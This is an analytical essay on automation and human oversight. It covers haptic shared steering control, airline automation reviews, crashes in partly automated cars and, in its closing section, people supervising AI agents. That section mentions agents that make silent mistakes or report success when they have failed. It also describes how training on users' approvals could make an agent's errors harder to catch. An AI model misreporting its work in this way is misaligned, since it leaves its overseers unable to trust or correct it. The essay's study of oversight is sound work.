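Lost awareness, late takeovers and fading skill all occur when a driver has stopped driving. A designer could try to avoid them by having the driver and the automation drive together. The usual method is haptic shared control, in which the automation pushes on the steering wheel or pedal with a force the driver can feel and resist. David Abbink and Joost de Winter, colleagues at Delft University of Technology, debated the method in front of students for about ten years, with Abbink arguing for sharing control and de Winter for trading it.

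### How driver and automation share a wheel

A computer first predicts how far the car will stray from its intended path. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, used a controller that looks 0.7 seconds ahead and calculates

torque = 2.0 × (0.08 × predicted distance from the lane centre + 0.9 × predicted error in heading)

A motor applies this torque to the steering wheel. The driver's torque adds to it or opposes it, and the sum determines how far the wheel turns. The same method works on an accelerator pedal, which can press back against the driver's foot when the car gets too close to the one ahead. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) describes a version without the push, in which only the driver turns the steering wheel and the computer adjusts the command before it reaches the front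 wheels.

The motor's stiffness sets the balance of authority between driver and computer. Stiffness is how much torque the motor applies for each radian of difference between the wheel's actual angle and the computer's target angle. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared a weak setting of 5.96 newton-metres per radian with a strong one of 18.46. If the wheel is 30 degrees from the target, the motor applies 3.1 newton-metres at the weak setting and 9.7 at the strong one.

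Suppose the computer wants the wheel 30 degrees to the left, while the driver wants to go straight on and holds the wheel with a stiffness of 6 newton-metres per radian. Ignoring the wheel's own tendency to straighten, it settles at

angle = 30° × motor stiffness / (motor stiffness + driver's stiffness)

This gives 15 degrees with the weak motor and 23 with the strong one. The driver can take more authority by tensing her arms or give it up by relaxing them. If the motor is stiff enough, she cannot override it, and the computer is in effect steering alone.

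### Abbink's case for sharing

Abbink's first premise is that most cars will need a driver for a long time, because automation cannot handle every road, and that the driver remains responsible in the meantime. Some taxis now run without a driver, but the premise still holds for the Level 2 cars that people buy.

His second premise is that the problems come from trading control, not from automation itself. A manufacturer can set up the same steering computer either to trade control with the driver or to share it, so trading is a design choice.

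Abbink's argument depends mostly on the third premise. A driver who keeps her hands on a shared wheel feels what the automation is trying to do, including when it begins to go wrong. Abbink expects this to keep her aware of the traffic and the automation's mode, keep her workload moderate, match her trust to what the system can do at that moment, and keep her practising steering. He concludes that designers should share control wherever the driver must be ready to intervene at any time. He would have them trade control instead once a manufacturer accepts responsibility while its automation drives.

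The best-known evidence for the third premise is a simulator experiment that Frank Flemisch and colleagues reported in 2008. The automation failed without warning just before a curve, leaving the driver in manual control. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation ran off the road.

Other findings are less favourable to shared control. Melman and colleagues cite a later simulator study in which drivers' steering oscillated dangerously after haptic guidance failed before a curve. Barendswaard, Petermeijer and colleagues, including Abbink, report that a force on the wheel can carry only limited information. A driver who feels a pull to the left cannot tell from the pull alone whether the computer has detected a cyclist or misread a road marking, so she may resist it and may struggle to understand how the controller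 works.

Holding the wheel also does not guarantee that a driver will act in time, as Volvo's test-track experiment showed. Those drivers were not sharing control, so the result does not refute Abbink, but it shows that he needs evidence of what the forces add beyond having hands on the wheel. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues acknowledged in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (2018) that solid evidence was lacking. They and other researchers had usually compared shared control with manual driving, not with traded control.

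### De Winter's case against it

De Winter argues that haptic guidance improves little on manual driving and brings problems of its own. A study by Melman and colleagues, co-written by De Winter and Abbink, supports both their views to some extent. Twenty-four people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a 2.2-metre lane marked by cones. They chose their own speed and drove the route by hand and with three kinds of guidance.

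| | By hand | Continuous guidance | Guidance that fades out between 125 and 130 km/h | Guidance only when about to leave the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 108.3 km/h |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 8.7 cm | 7.4 cm | 7.4 cm | 8.6 cm |
| Time outside the cones | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
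| Drivers' rating of workload, out of 100 | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

Continuous guidance brought the car only 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane. De Winter adds that automation keeps to a lane better than people do, so if accuracy were the goal, drivers would not need to have their hands on the wheel. But in a lane this narrow, all three kinds of guidance roughly halved the time the car spent outside the cones, which is not a negligible gain. Abbink replies that he wants shared control mainly for when automation fails, and an experiment in which it never fails cannot test that use.

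The higher speed is an example of behavioural adaptation, in which people respond to a safety feature in ways its designers did not intend and lose some of the benefit. In a 1996 study that Melman and colleagues cite, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely than taxis without them. A car at 113.3 km/h has 15 per cent more energy to lose in a crash than one at 105.7 km/h. Drivers with continuous guidance still kept larger margins to the edge of the lane than they did when driving manually, so the extra speed did not cancel the benefit on the test track. However, the track had no traffic or obstacles, and the extra speed would matter most around them.

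Designers can prevent this adaptation by making the guidance fade out at high speed. Drivers with this kind of guidance went about as fast as they did by hand. Of the 24 drivers, 14 never reached the speed at which it began to fade, so knowing that they would lose the help was apparently enough to keep them from speeding up. De Winter would rather have the car limit its own speed, which is a form of traded control.

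He also objects that the driver and the computer will sometimes steer toward different goals. If the driver starts to change lanes while the computer is holding the lane, the wheel pushes back, and a driver who finds this annoying may switch the system off. Some designs reduce the conflict. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, proposed a controller that weakens its assistance when it estimates that the driver's goal differs from the computer's. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes guidance that weakens as the driver grips harder. This guidance gave a relatively low risk of leaving the lane, whereas the other kinds tested did not do significantly better than manual driving. De Winter expects some conflicts to remain, because no computer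 can always predict what a driver intends.

Mode errors can occur with shared control too. When the car is already on the computer's path, the force may be too weak to feel, so the driver cannot tell from the wheel whether the system is on.

De Winter's last objection is that sharing control might harm skill more than trading it. Research on motor learning suggests that physically guiding people's movements does not help them learn and may hold them back. A new driver who always has guidance might therefore never learn to steer well without it, though that is different from losing a skill they already had. Neither De Winter's suggestion nor Abbink's expectation that sharing control would protect skill has been tested.

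### Counting collisions in emergencies

De Winter's most striking argument is based on the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Forty-eight people in three groups drove a simulator at 60 km/h, steering by hand. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane about one second ahead, and the automation steered left to avoid it. In one group, the driver's steering had no effect during the manoeuvre. Drivers in the other two groups kept control of the wheel but felt guidance from the automation, which was strong in one group and weak in the other.

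The automation worked for the first eight obstacles, then failed without warning in the final trial. For half of each group it did not respond to an obstacle, and for the other half it steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| What the automation did | Collisions with driver disconnected | Collisions with strong guidance | Collisions with weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered round the obstacle | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
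| Did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Steered into oncoming traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

De Winter treats the disconnected group as traded control. He supposes that the automation acts correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and steers into traffic in the other 1 per cent. In 1,000 emergencies, the expected numbers of collisions are:

- driver disconnected: 990 × 0 + 10 × 8/8 = 10
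- strong guidance: 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 = 55
- weak guidance: 990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 = 228

Most collisions with guidance happen when the automation is right but the driver interferes with it or does not steer enough. The ranking depends on how often the automation is right.

| Emergencies handled correctly | Driver disconnected | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 48 | 227 |
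| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

The order reverses at a reliability of about 73 per cent. No manufacturer would sell a system that unreliable, but this supports de Winter's conclusion only if faults are counted per emergency. In the experiment, the automation steered into traffic when there was no emergency. On the road, such false activations could happen at any time, and a car spends nearly all its time outside emergencies, so the comparison should use the number of false activations per real emergency. With the same collision rates, weak guidance becomes the safest option once there are more than about 36 false activations for every 100 emergencies. If a driver meets such an emergency once in 100,000 kilometres, disconnecting the driver would be safer only if the automation went more than about 276,000 kilometres between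 false activations.

Treating the simulated failures as representative also makes false activations look worse than they would usually be, because each one sent the car towards oncoming traffic. On a real road, the other lane is often empty. The failure rates are rough, since each comes from eight people. For the 3 collisions in 8 with weak guidance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent. The zero in the first row was guaranteed, because the researchers programmed the automation to avoid every obstacle and the driver could not interfere.

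Abbink objects that emergency systems do not belong in the debate, because they act only at the last moment, when a person can no longer do the job. De Winter replies that this excludes the best examples of traded control. Abbink is right about this experiment, since its drivers steered by hand until the emergency and had no long period of supervision in which to lose awareness. The experiment is good evidence for letting a reliable computer make an emergency manoeuvre alone, but it provides little evidence about whether a driver should spend an hour watching a computer steer.

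The trials in which the automation did nothing are more relevant to that question. Drivers who were used to being disconnected hit the obstacle most often, perhaps because they waited for the computer to act. But the differences between the groups in these trials were not statistically significant.

### Comparisons that use the same controller

A fair comparison of shared and traded control has to use the same controller for both, because otherwise a difference in results may come from the quality of the automation. Few experiments have done this. The most recent is in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 people overtook slower vehicles on a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the controller steered towards a collision with a motorcyclist unless the driver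 intervened, and it gave no warning.

With shared control, the driver's and the controller's torques always added together. With traded control, the controller gave way completely when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres, and began to take over again after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations shorter |
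| Highest torque the driver applied | 0.57 standard deviations lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 standard deviations longer |
| Opposing torques on the wheel | No significant difference |
| Smoothness of the car's path | No significant difference |

These results favour Abbink, but the large difference in reaction time may come partly from how it was measured. The researchers timed the driver's response from the start of opposing torques in one condition and from the transfer of authority in the other. Time to collision does not have this problem, and sharing had a modest advantage on that measure. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, sharing did not reduce conflict on the wheel.

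The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in all eight automated trials, each lasting less than two minutes. They had little chance to become complacent or drowsy, and Abbink would expect sharing to help most when drivers are in those states. All were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community. George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

In an earlier test-track study, Bastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues, again including Abbink and de Winter, had a single controller guide a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over and switched the automation off, while with shared control they steered away with it still on but had to push against the wheel. They preferred shared control. However, drivers could see the fault well in advance, and their preference does not show which method prevents more crashes.

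### Petermeijer's proposal

Petermeijer, who closed the debates, thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complex the surroundings are for the automation, and therefore on how much time the driver has to take over. On a quiet motorway, a car can often predict its limits and request a takeover early, so trading is safe and lets the driver do something else. In a busier setting, the automation may fail unpredictably, and a driver who shares control already has her hands on the wheel and can correct it at once. In a crowded city centre, even shared control may have to switch off and leave her to drive by hand.

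He draws this as three hypothetical curves of performance against complexity. The curve for traded control is highest at the simple end, the curve for shared control is highest in the middle, and the curve for manual driving extends furthest into the complex end. No experiment has measured where they cross, and the crossing points would move as automation improved. Abbink and colleagues had already accepted part of the proposal in 2018, when they wrote that trading may be preferable if the person has enough time to get back in the loop.

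The proposal is plausible, but complexity is hard to separate from the quality of the automation. A junction that one car handles easily may be beyond the limits of another. An experiment could test the idea by comparing shared and traded control, using the same controller on increasingly difficult roads, with long drives and rare failures. A car can also combine the two methods, for example by sharing the steering in ordinary driving and letting the computer swerve alone when a collision is a second away. Its designers would then have to decide what happens to the driver's hands when the wheel, which she could overrule until then, suddenly turns without her.

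## Whether the problems have persisted

Writers on automation often say that the problems Bainbridge described in 1983 are still with us. That could mean any of three things:

- People who supervise automation still become complacent, lose awareness and take over badly when researchers test them.
- Investigators still find these failings behind accidents.
- The failings do as much harm per flight, hour or mile as they used to.

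The first claim can be true even if the third is false. If automation fails less often, people may be as bad at taking over as ever while far fewer of them get hurt.

Recent experiments support the first claim. In 2025 researchers still found pathologists abandoning correct judgements for an AI's wrong ones, and drivers of Level 2 cars still look away from the road more than people driving by hand. Human attention has not changed since 1983, so this is not surprising. The support is weaker for experienced professionals, such as the Norwegian doctors and the nuclear operators. Experimenters also decide how often the automation fails, so we cannot tell from their results how much harm automation does in everyday use.

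### Official reviews of airline flying

In 1996 an FAA team reviewed how airline crews used cockpit automation. The team considered flying very safe, but found weaknesses across manufacturers and airlines in how crews managed automation and kept track of the situation. PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, later updated that review. By then the FAA had revised its design rules for autopilots, and many airlines gave more training in mode awareness. Some required pilots to call out every mode change.

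The working group examined 26 accidents and 20 major incidents that had occurred around the world since the 1996 review. It recorded which problems the original investigators had identified.

| Problem identified by investigators | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Pilots were out of the control loop and unprepared to take over | More than 50% |
| Reliance on automation had reduced the pilots' awareness | More than 50% |
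| Pilots selected the wrong mode | 27% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | About 25% |

These figures are good evidence that investigators kept finding the same causes. They are not rates, as the working group warned. It chose accidents that involved flight path management systems, so a factor's share of these accidents may differ from its share of all accidents. The sample is also small, and 27 per cent of 26 accidents is only seven. Most of the entries about awareness depend on what investigators inferred after the event, which is open to Flach's objection.

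The working group had better evidence from normal flying, because trained observers had watched crews on 9,155 flights. When observers rated a crew's use of automation as poor or marginal during the climb or descent, how the crew handled the modes had contributed in more than 40 per cent of cases. Some crews became confused even when they called out and cross-checked the modes correctly. Crews who avoided confusion worked out in advance what a mode would do, and discussed it more thoroughly than their procedures required.

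The working group found less evidence on manual skill. Almost every group it interviewed mentioned a possible decline, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on how well their pilots fly by hand.

Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew by hand, although it estimated that automation was in use for 90 per cent of flight time. The agency had encouraged more manual flying in 2013 but had not checked whether airlines responded. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. These findings give good reason to doubt that the remedies had reached pilots, but the audit did not measure whether pilots' skills had declined.

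The auditors also cited a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standards. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. The study attributed the low scores partly to a decline in manual skill, but the scores alone don't show whether the pilots' skills had declined or had never been good.

The same audit includes an older figure from the NTSB, which found monitoring errors in 31 of the 37 (84 per cent) American airline accidents that it reviewed from 1978 to 1990, when cockpits were much less automated. The NTSB had selected accidents in which the crew played a part, so this figure is not typical of all accidents either. But it means that poor monitoring was common before modern automation, so investigators cannot blame automation for every case they find now.

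European regulators still list the same concerns. EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026) ranks aircraft upset, an unintended state such as extreme pitch or bank, as the highest risk in commercial air transport. It names mode confusion and degraded manual flying skills among the influences, along with workload and weather. Upsets are rare, but EASA ranks them highest because recovery is difficult, so the ranking is compatible with a falling number of accidents.

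### Fewer accidents per flight

By 2013, according to PARC/CAST, the accident rate in commercial aviation was at its lowest ever. Two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States when Bainbridge published her paper, but thirty years later whole years passed without one. The record has since worsened, with 67 people killed in January 2025 when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, although that was not a case of pilots failing to take over from an autopilot.

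The working group credited automation with some of the improvement, alongside better training, procedures and safety data. Terrain warning systems greatly reduced the risk of flying into the ground. Airbus's annual accident statistics show that the newest and most automated generation of airliners has a lower fatal accident rate per flight than earlier generations. Airbus sells those aircraft, however, and the comparison cannot isolate automation's effect because they differ from older ones in many other ways. Still, the lower rate makes it hard to argue that automation has made airline flying more dangerous overall.

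A fall in the total accident rate does not prove that automation-related accidents have become rarer, because a drop in other kinds of accidents may account for the whole fall. Suppose that a given number of flights once produced 100 accidents, 10 involving a failure to supervise automation, and that the same number now produces 20, including 6 of that kind.

| | Then | Now |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 100 | 20 |
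| Accidents involving poor supervision of automation | 10 | 6 |
| Their share of all accidents | 10% | 30% |

If the overall accident rate per flight fell by 80 per cent while the share of accidents involving automation rose from 10 to 30 per cent, an investigator would see the share triple even though the risk of such an accident per flight had fallen by 40 per cent. For that risk to stay level, the share would have had to rise to 50 per cent. If the share had started above 20 per cent, the risk must have fallen, because the share could not exceed 100 per cent.

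The official reviews do not give the two shares needed to do this calculation with real numbers. For airlines, total harm per flight has fallen. Harm per flight from poor supervision has probably fallen too, given how large the total drop is, but nobody has measured it consistently enough to be sure.

### Why counts of reports mislead

The same warnings recur outside the airlines. In November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), in which the FAA and industry study accidents in private and other non-airline flying, warned that reliance on autopilots and weak hand-flying can contribute to flying into terrain. AVweb reported the committee's estimate of about 40 such accidents a year, roughly half of them fatal. The committee explained that an autopilot can hold height and heading while ice builds up or a sensor fails, so the pilot does not notice the problem. Similarly,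 when an engine lost power on the 747 over the Pacific in 1985, the autopilot kept correcting the aircraft's course, which hid from the crew how little more the autopilot could correct.

However, the 40 accidents include all causes, and many have little to do with automation. In a GAJSC study of 41 terrain accidents, 11 pilots flying by sight continued into cloud or poor visibility, a mistake pilots made long before they had autopilots. All 11 accidents were fatal, although six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments.

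The warning also does not indicate a new increase. The committee chooses monthly safety topics well in advance, and GAJSC's *Avoiding Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents* is its outline for November 2026. The outline credits technology with a dramatic fall in these accidents over 20 years, and its teaching points do not mention automation. The topic for November 2025 was GAJSC's *Overreliance on Automation*, and FAA's *CFIT/Automation Overreliance* gave much the same warning in February 2022. The series is evidence that experts remain concerned and think automation both prevents terrain accidents and contributes to some.

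The number of reported automation problems can rise for several reasons even when the risk has not changed, so counting reports may be less objective than it seems. The figures in the table are invented.

| What changes | Before | After | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flying hours with automation engaged | 60% | 90% | 1.5 times as many |
| Share of incidents that pilots choose to report | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times as many |
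| Share of relevant reports that analysts attribute to automation | 40% | 60% | 1.5 times as many |

Together these changes multiply the count by about 3.4, with no change in the risk per hour of automated flight. The third change matters because investigators now know to look for mode confusion and complacency. An investigator in 1975 might have recorded the same event as a navigation error. PARC/CAST describes how pilots of older aircraft sometimes set the wrong radio frequency and the autopilot followed it. People at the time called this a navigation error.

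Automation can account for a growing share of incident reports even if the number of automation reports stays the same. *Children of the Magenta Line* (2026), a press release from the aviation data company AviatorDB, reports that the share of automation-related reports in NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System rose from 8.6 per cent in 2015 to 11.2 per cent in 2024, and concludes that dependence on automation is getting worse. But the share would rise by the same amount if pilots filed 86 automation reports in both years while their other reports fell from 914 to 682.

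The company also puts the fatal accident rate in general aviation at a record low of 0.65 per 100,000 hours in 2023. One would not expect this if confusion with autopilots were killing a growing number of pilots, though such confusion could still have become more common. Researchers could follow up on the company's figures by drawing a random sample of reports from each year and having analysts classify them by the same rules, without knowing the year. They would still need to know how many hours pilots flew with automation and how willing pilots were to file reports.

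### Crashes in partly automated cars

Investigators of car crashes also keep finding overreliance, as they did at Williston. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough information, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds. The investigation covered only crashes, so it left out drivers who saw a hazard in time and braked.

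Ford's BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways, while a camera checks that they are watching the road. On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise struck a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas, killing the other driver. On 3 March another struck two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing two people. Both crashes happened at night.

In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of BlueCruise, which covered about 129,000 cars. The agency reported that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or more, in order to reduce false detections. The system therefore fails without warning the driver. Uber's engineers had made a similar trade-off when they delayed their test car's braking. This limit meant the driver had to act, but it doesn't explain why the driver failed to do so. Overreliance may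 be one reason, but impairment may be another in the Philadelphia case, where police charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence.

The number of crashes and the number of cars are not enough to calculate a death rate per mile. The American average in 2023 was about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or three deaths in about 240 million miles. To judge BlueCruise's safety, a researcher would need to know how far people had driven with it engaged, and the death rate for similar drivers on the same kind of motorway at the same times of day.

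The regulator's wider data have the same gap. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use shortly beforehand. Some cars send crash data to their manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if someone complains. A company with better data can therefore appear to have more dangerous cars. NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules in June 2025, so a fall in the count after that date does not prove that driving became safer. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, citing 58 reports of traffic violations. The investigation covered about 2.9 million cars, but that figure does not show how many miles they drove with the system on.

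For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles without it. These rates are not directly comparable, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

Suppose that drivers crash once in 3 million miles on motorways and once in 750,000 miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 95 per cent of Autopilot miles are on motorways, there will be one crash per 2.6 million Autopilot miles. If only 20 per cent of miles without Autopilot are on motorways, there will be one crash per 880,000 of those miles. Autopilot would look about three times as safe even though it made no difference. The gap Tesla reports is wider, but other differences could contribute to it, including the age of the cars and drivers' habit of taking over when conditions get difficult.

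Studies of insurance data avoid part of this problem by comparing whole cars, regardless of which system was on. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its affiliate, which analyses insurance losses, studied partial automation in Nissan and BMW models. They found clear benefits from crash warnings and automatic emergency braking, but no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented additional crashes. This finding gives weak support to the manufacturers' safety claims, but it doesn't show that the systems increase crashes. In driving, investigators still find the old causes, but the trend in harm per automated mile is unknown.

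### Looking back at Bainbridge

Several papers reviewed Bainbridge's argument decades later. *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an editorial for its fortieth anniversary, reports that Gordon Baxter and colleagues found in 2012 that it still applied to modern systems. They were especially concerned about loss of skill and the difficulty of monitoring complex technology in real time. They worked from reported cases, which can show that a problem still occurs but not how common it is.

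The editorial also reports 2,826 citations of Bainbridge's paper on Google Scholar. The count measures how much people discuss the paper, including people who disagree with it, and a problem can become rarer while more people write about it.

Endsley's 2017 review, *From Here to Autonomy*, draws more on experiments. She described an "automation conundrum" in which the person overseeing a system becomes less likely to notice a problem and be able to take over as designers add automation and make it more reliable. Her review is good evidence that this mechanism persists, particularly in laboratory tasks. The evidence does not show that it is a general law, because the nuclear studies have not established it for expert crews. The conundrum also describes only how well people cope with a failure, so it does not tell us how often they have to.

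Barry Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, used accidents as evidence in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2018). His most striking example is a mistake that airline crews made three times over about 30 years. Each time, the pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling their speed on the approach and did not notice that it wasn't.

| Accident | Speed the crew had selected | What happened |
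|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | 155 knots | The autothrottle malfunctioned, and the aircraft landed about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway |
| Amsterdam, 2009 | 144 knots | The autothrottle malfunctioned, and the speed fell to 107 knots before the aircraft crashed |
| San Francisco, 2013 (Asiana 214) | 137 knots | The autothrottle worked as designed in a mode that did not control speed |

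Governments had published their findings on the first two accidents, and airlines normally study such reports and change their training. Strauch therefore argues that repeated exposure to an error does not necessarily remove its cause. The cases support that conclusion but do not establish a trend, because he chose them for their similarity and airlines made hundreds of millions of flights in those years.

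He also describes an accident at sea that closely matches Bainbridge's prediction that an operator who takes over without a feel for the process might set it oscillating. A cruise ship's captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander off its heading. To silence the alarms, they raised the limit on how sharply it could turn. They then handed over to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. When the turns grew, he switched to manual steering, and his corrections made the ship swing further each way until it heeled 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were injured.

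Strauch concedes that accidents in aviation, oil refining and nuclear power have become less frequent, and thinks this is probably a real improvement. He still calls the ironies of automation unresolved, because as long as automation can fail, people will have to be available to deal with the failures. In that sense the problem will persist however rare accidents become, so accident rates can neither support nor refute his conclusion.

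Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's criticism to the discipline of human factors. They argue that its specialists treat people as unreliable machine parts and try to control their variability with training, procedures, design and more automation. But the work people do always differs from the work designers imagined, and people adapt to make up the difference. If designers suppress that variability, they lose the adaptation that keeps the system running.

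Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of anaesthetic teams using a new computerised patient monitor. Before each heart operation, the teams went through a long routine of connecting, labelling and rearranging the displays so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the computer never produced it on its own.

This criticism affects the second persistence claim most. An investigator who starts from a list of human failings will find some of them in almost any accident, and will seldom record the adaptations that prevented other accidents. PARC/CAST had noticed the same bias, reporting that very few data sources record what pilots do well. In its own data, crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, almost always without an accident.

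The criticism is weaker against experiments with a comparison group, such as Skitka's, because they record successes as well as failures. Hollnagel and Dekker also argue from examples and do not test whether systems designed on their principles have fewer accidents.

### People supervising AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running code or sending messages. The user typically sets the goal, approves some actions and steps in if something goes wrong, which is a form of supervisory control. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi use Bainbridge's argument to warn that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper reviews other people's research and reports no new data.

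1. Agents can make costly or irreversible mistakes that nobody can fully anticipate in testing, so someone has to supervise them as they work.
2. That person must follow a long and rapid record of the agent's reasoning and actions while also pursuing their own goal.
3. Faced with one request after another, people stop looking closely at what they approve. Developers call this approval fatigue.
4. People who let agents do the work also lose practice, and beginners may never learn enough to judge the results.
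5. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, training will favour output that is easy to approve, which makes careful supervision still less likely.

The first two steps describe how people use agents today. Users' accounts and studies of programmers support the third, and some of those programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The evidence for the fourth comes largely from research on other tasks. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less with AI help, but nobody tested whether they became worse at supervising it. The fifth is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential feedback loop.

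Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that agents take actions rather than return results for a person to evaluate, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The first point is sound, but it does not mean that people cannot adapt. Data on how people use agents can partly test whether they do.

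In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so their greater use of automatic approval is not clear evidence of growing complacency.

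A plausible explanation is that people change how they supervise. People who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step before it happens, while people who let the agent run have to watch it and stop it when it goes wrong. Letting it run may be a sensible use of attention, or it may leave more mistakes uncaught. It is unclear from the data which is true, because an interruption might prevent serious damage or only change the style of some code. Users with 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in whether people consider its agent safe to leave running.

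Approval rates are even harder to interpret. Anthropic has also reported that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. If 2 per cent of requests were dangerous, a supervisor who refused only those would approve 98 per cent, and one who approved everything without reading would approve 100 per cent. A supervisor who refused 7 per cent of requests at random would match the reported rate but still approve about 93 per cent of the dangerous ones.

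Mitchell and colleagues proposed a remedy that would also provide better evidence, which is to plant known errors in an agent's work, much as Skitka planted wrong directives. An organisation can then record whether supervisors catch them. To test for complacency, it would have to follow the same people over months and allow for the time and effort a careful check takes, as Moray and Inagaki insisted. Measuring deskilling would also require a comparison group that kept doing the task without an agent.

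Some of the older theory fits agents better than the rest.

| Older finding or idea | How well it transfers to agents |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Well. Experiments with doctors already show people following wrong AI advice |
| Complacency when people have other work to do | Probably. Users often do something else while an agent runs, but direct tests are scarce |
| Silent failures | Well. An agent can make a mistake and continue, or report success when it has failed |
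| Lost situation awareness | In part. A user can lose track of the agent's work, but can often pause it and read the record |
| Takeover times in seconds | Mostly an analogy. Stopping a program is usually safe, unlike letting go of an aircraft |
| Loss of established skill | Unproven. The best evidence so far concerns skills that beginners fail to acquire |

This difference in takeovers affects how agents should be designed. Bainbridge thought that a plant should shut itself down where this is simple and cheap, and many agents can stop with little disruption. A user who needs ten minutes to understand what an agent has done usually has that time. But stopping comes too late once the agent has deleted a database or sent a payment, so it makes sense to require approval for irreversible actions and relatively few others. Asking less often would also reduce approval fatigue.

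Wilson and colleagues objected that "human in the loop" is a poor metaphor for systems that only recommend decisions. The objection applies less to agents, which act on files and accounts and use the results to choose their next step. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear has no close counterpart in the older research, because the autopilots in those studies did not change according to which of their mistakes pilots had overlooked. Developers can, however, train an agent on its users' approvals. If users approve mistakes they fail to notice, this training may make the agent's remaining errors harder to catch, even if its supervisors stay as attentive as before.
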